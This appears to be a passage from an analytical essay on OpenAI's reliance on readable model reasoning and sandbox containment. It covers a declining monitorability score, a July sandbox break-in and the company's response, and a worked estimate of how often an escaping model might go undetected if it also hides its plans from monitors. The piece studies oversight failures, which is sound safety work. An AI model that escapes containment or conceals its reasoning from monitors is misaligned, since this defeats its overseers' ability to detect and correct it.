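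Pachocki replies that the difficulties are "not necessarily insurmountable" and that OpenAI is working on them. None of the three causes he gives for the weakening of the assumption is a new architecture, and at least one follows partly from OpenAI's own decisions. The company chose to build agents that talk to customers and to one another, so it has to supervise more of what they write. Such products may be worth building despite this. Korbak and colleagues had suggested that a developer considering a design without readable reasoning should document its decision when releasing the model. Critics could then respond to the documented decision instead of relying on leaks.

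### Whether stating the assumption helped

OpenAI acted much earlier on readable reasoning than on containment. Two years before Pachocki's essay, it designed o1-preview to account for the danger of supervising reasoning, and it discovered the decline through its own evaluations rather than an accident. It had no comparable rule for protecting its sandboxes, and it overlooked signs of trouble for weeks.

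OpenAI responded more forcefully to the failure of containment than to the decline in monitoring. Within weeks of the break-in it had stopped work, rebuilt systems and accepted a large increase in costs. The decline in monitoring led to more research and a call for voluntary slowdowns across the industry. According to AFP, OpenAI had begun rolling out Astra on 3 September, three days before Pachocki's essay appeared. Neither the essay nor the 2025 paper specified how far monitoring could deteriorate before a developer should stop relying on it. OpenAI was tracking how well monitoring worked but had published no threshold for action comparable to the Thames planners' limit of 50 closures a year.

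There are other explanations for the difference. A break-in at another company attracts investigators and reporters, while a falling score on an internal test causes no immediate harm. A developer can resume training after repairing a sandbox, but restoring readable reasoning might require a less capable model. Pachocki also wrote after the July incident, which may have made him more willing to discuss weaknesses in public. We have only one company and two assumptions, one of which it had partly stated in a table, so we can reasonably conclude at most that stating an assumption helped OpenAI notice it weakening.

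The two assumptions have also become more dependent on each other. Now that OpenAI trusts its sandboxes less, it relies more on monitors, some of which read the model's reasoning. Suppose a model escapes from its sandbox in 1% of runs and monitors miss 5% of escapes. If these failures were independent, an escape would go unnoticed in 0.05% of runs. But a model capable of escaping may also be good at hiding its plans. If monitors missed half of the escapes, the figure would be 0.5%, ten times as high. OpenAI could learn something about this by replaying the July incident without the written reasoning, to see how quickly its other monitors would have flagged it.
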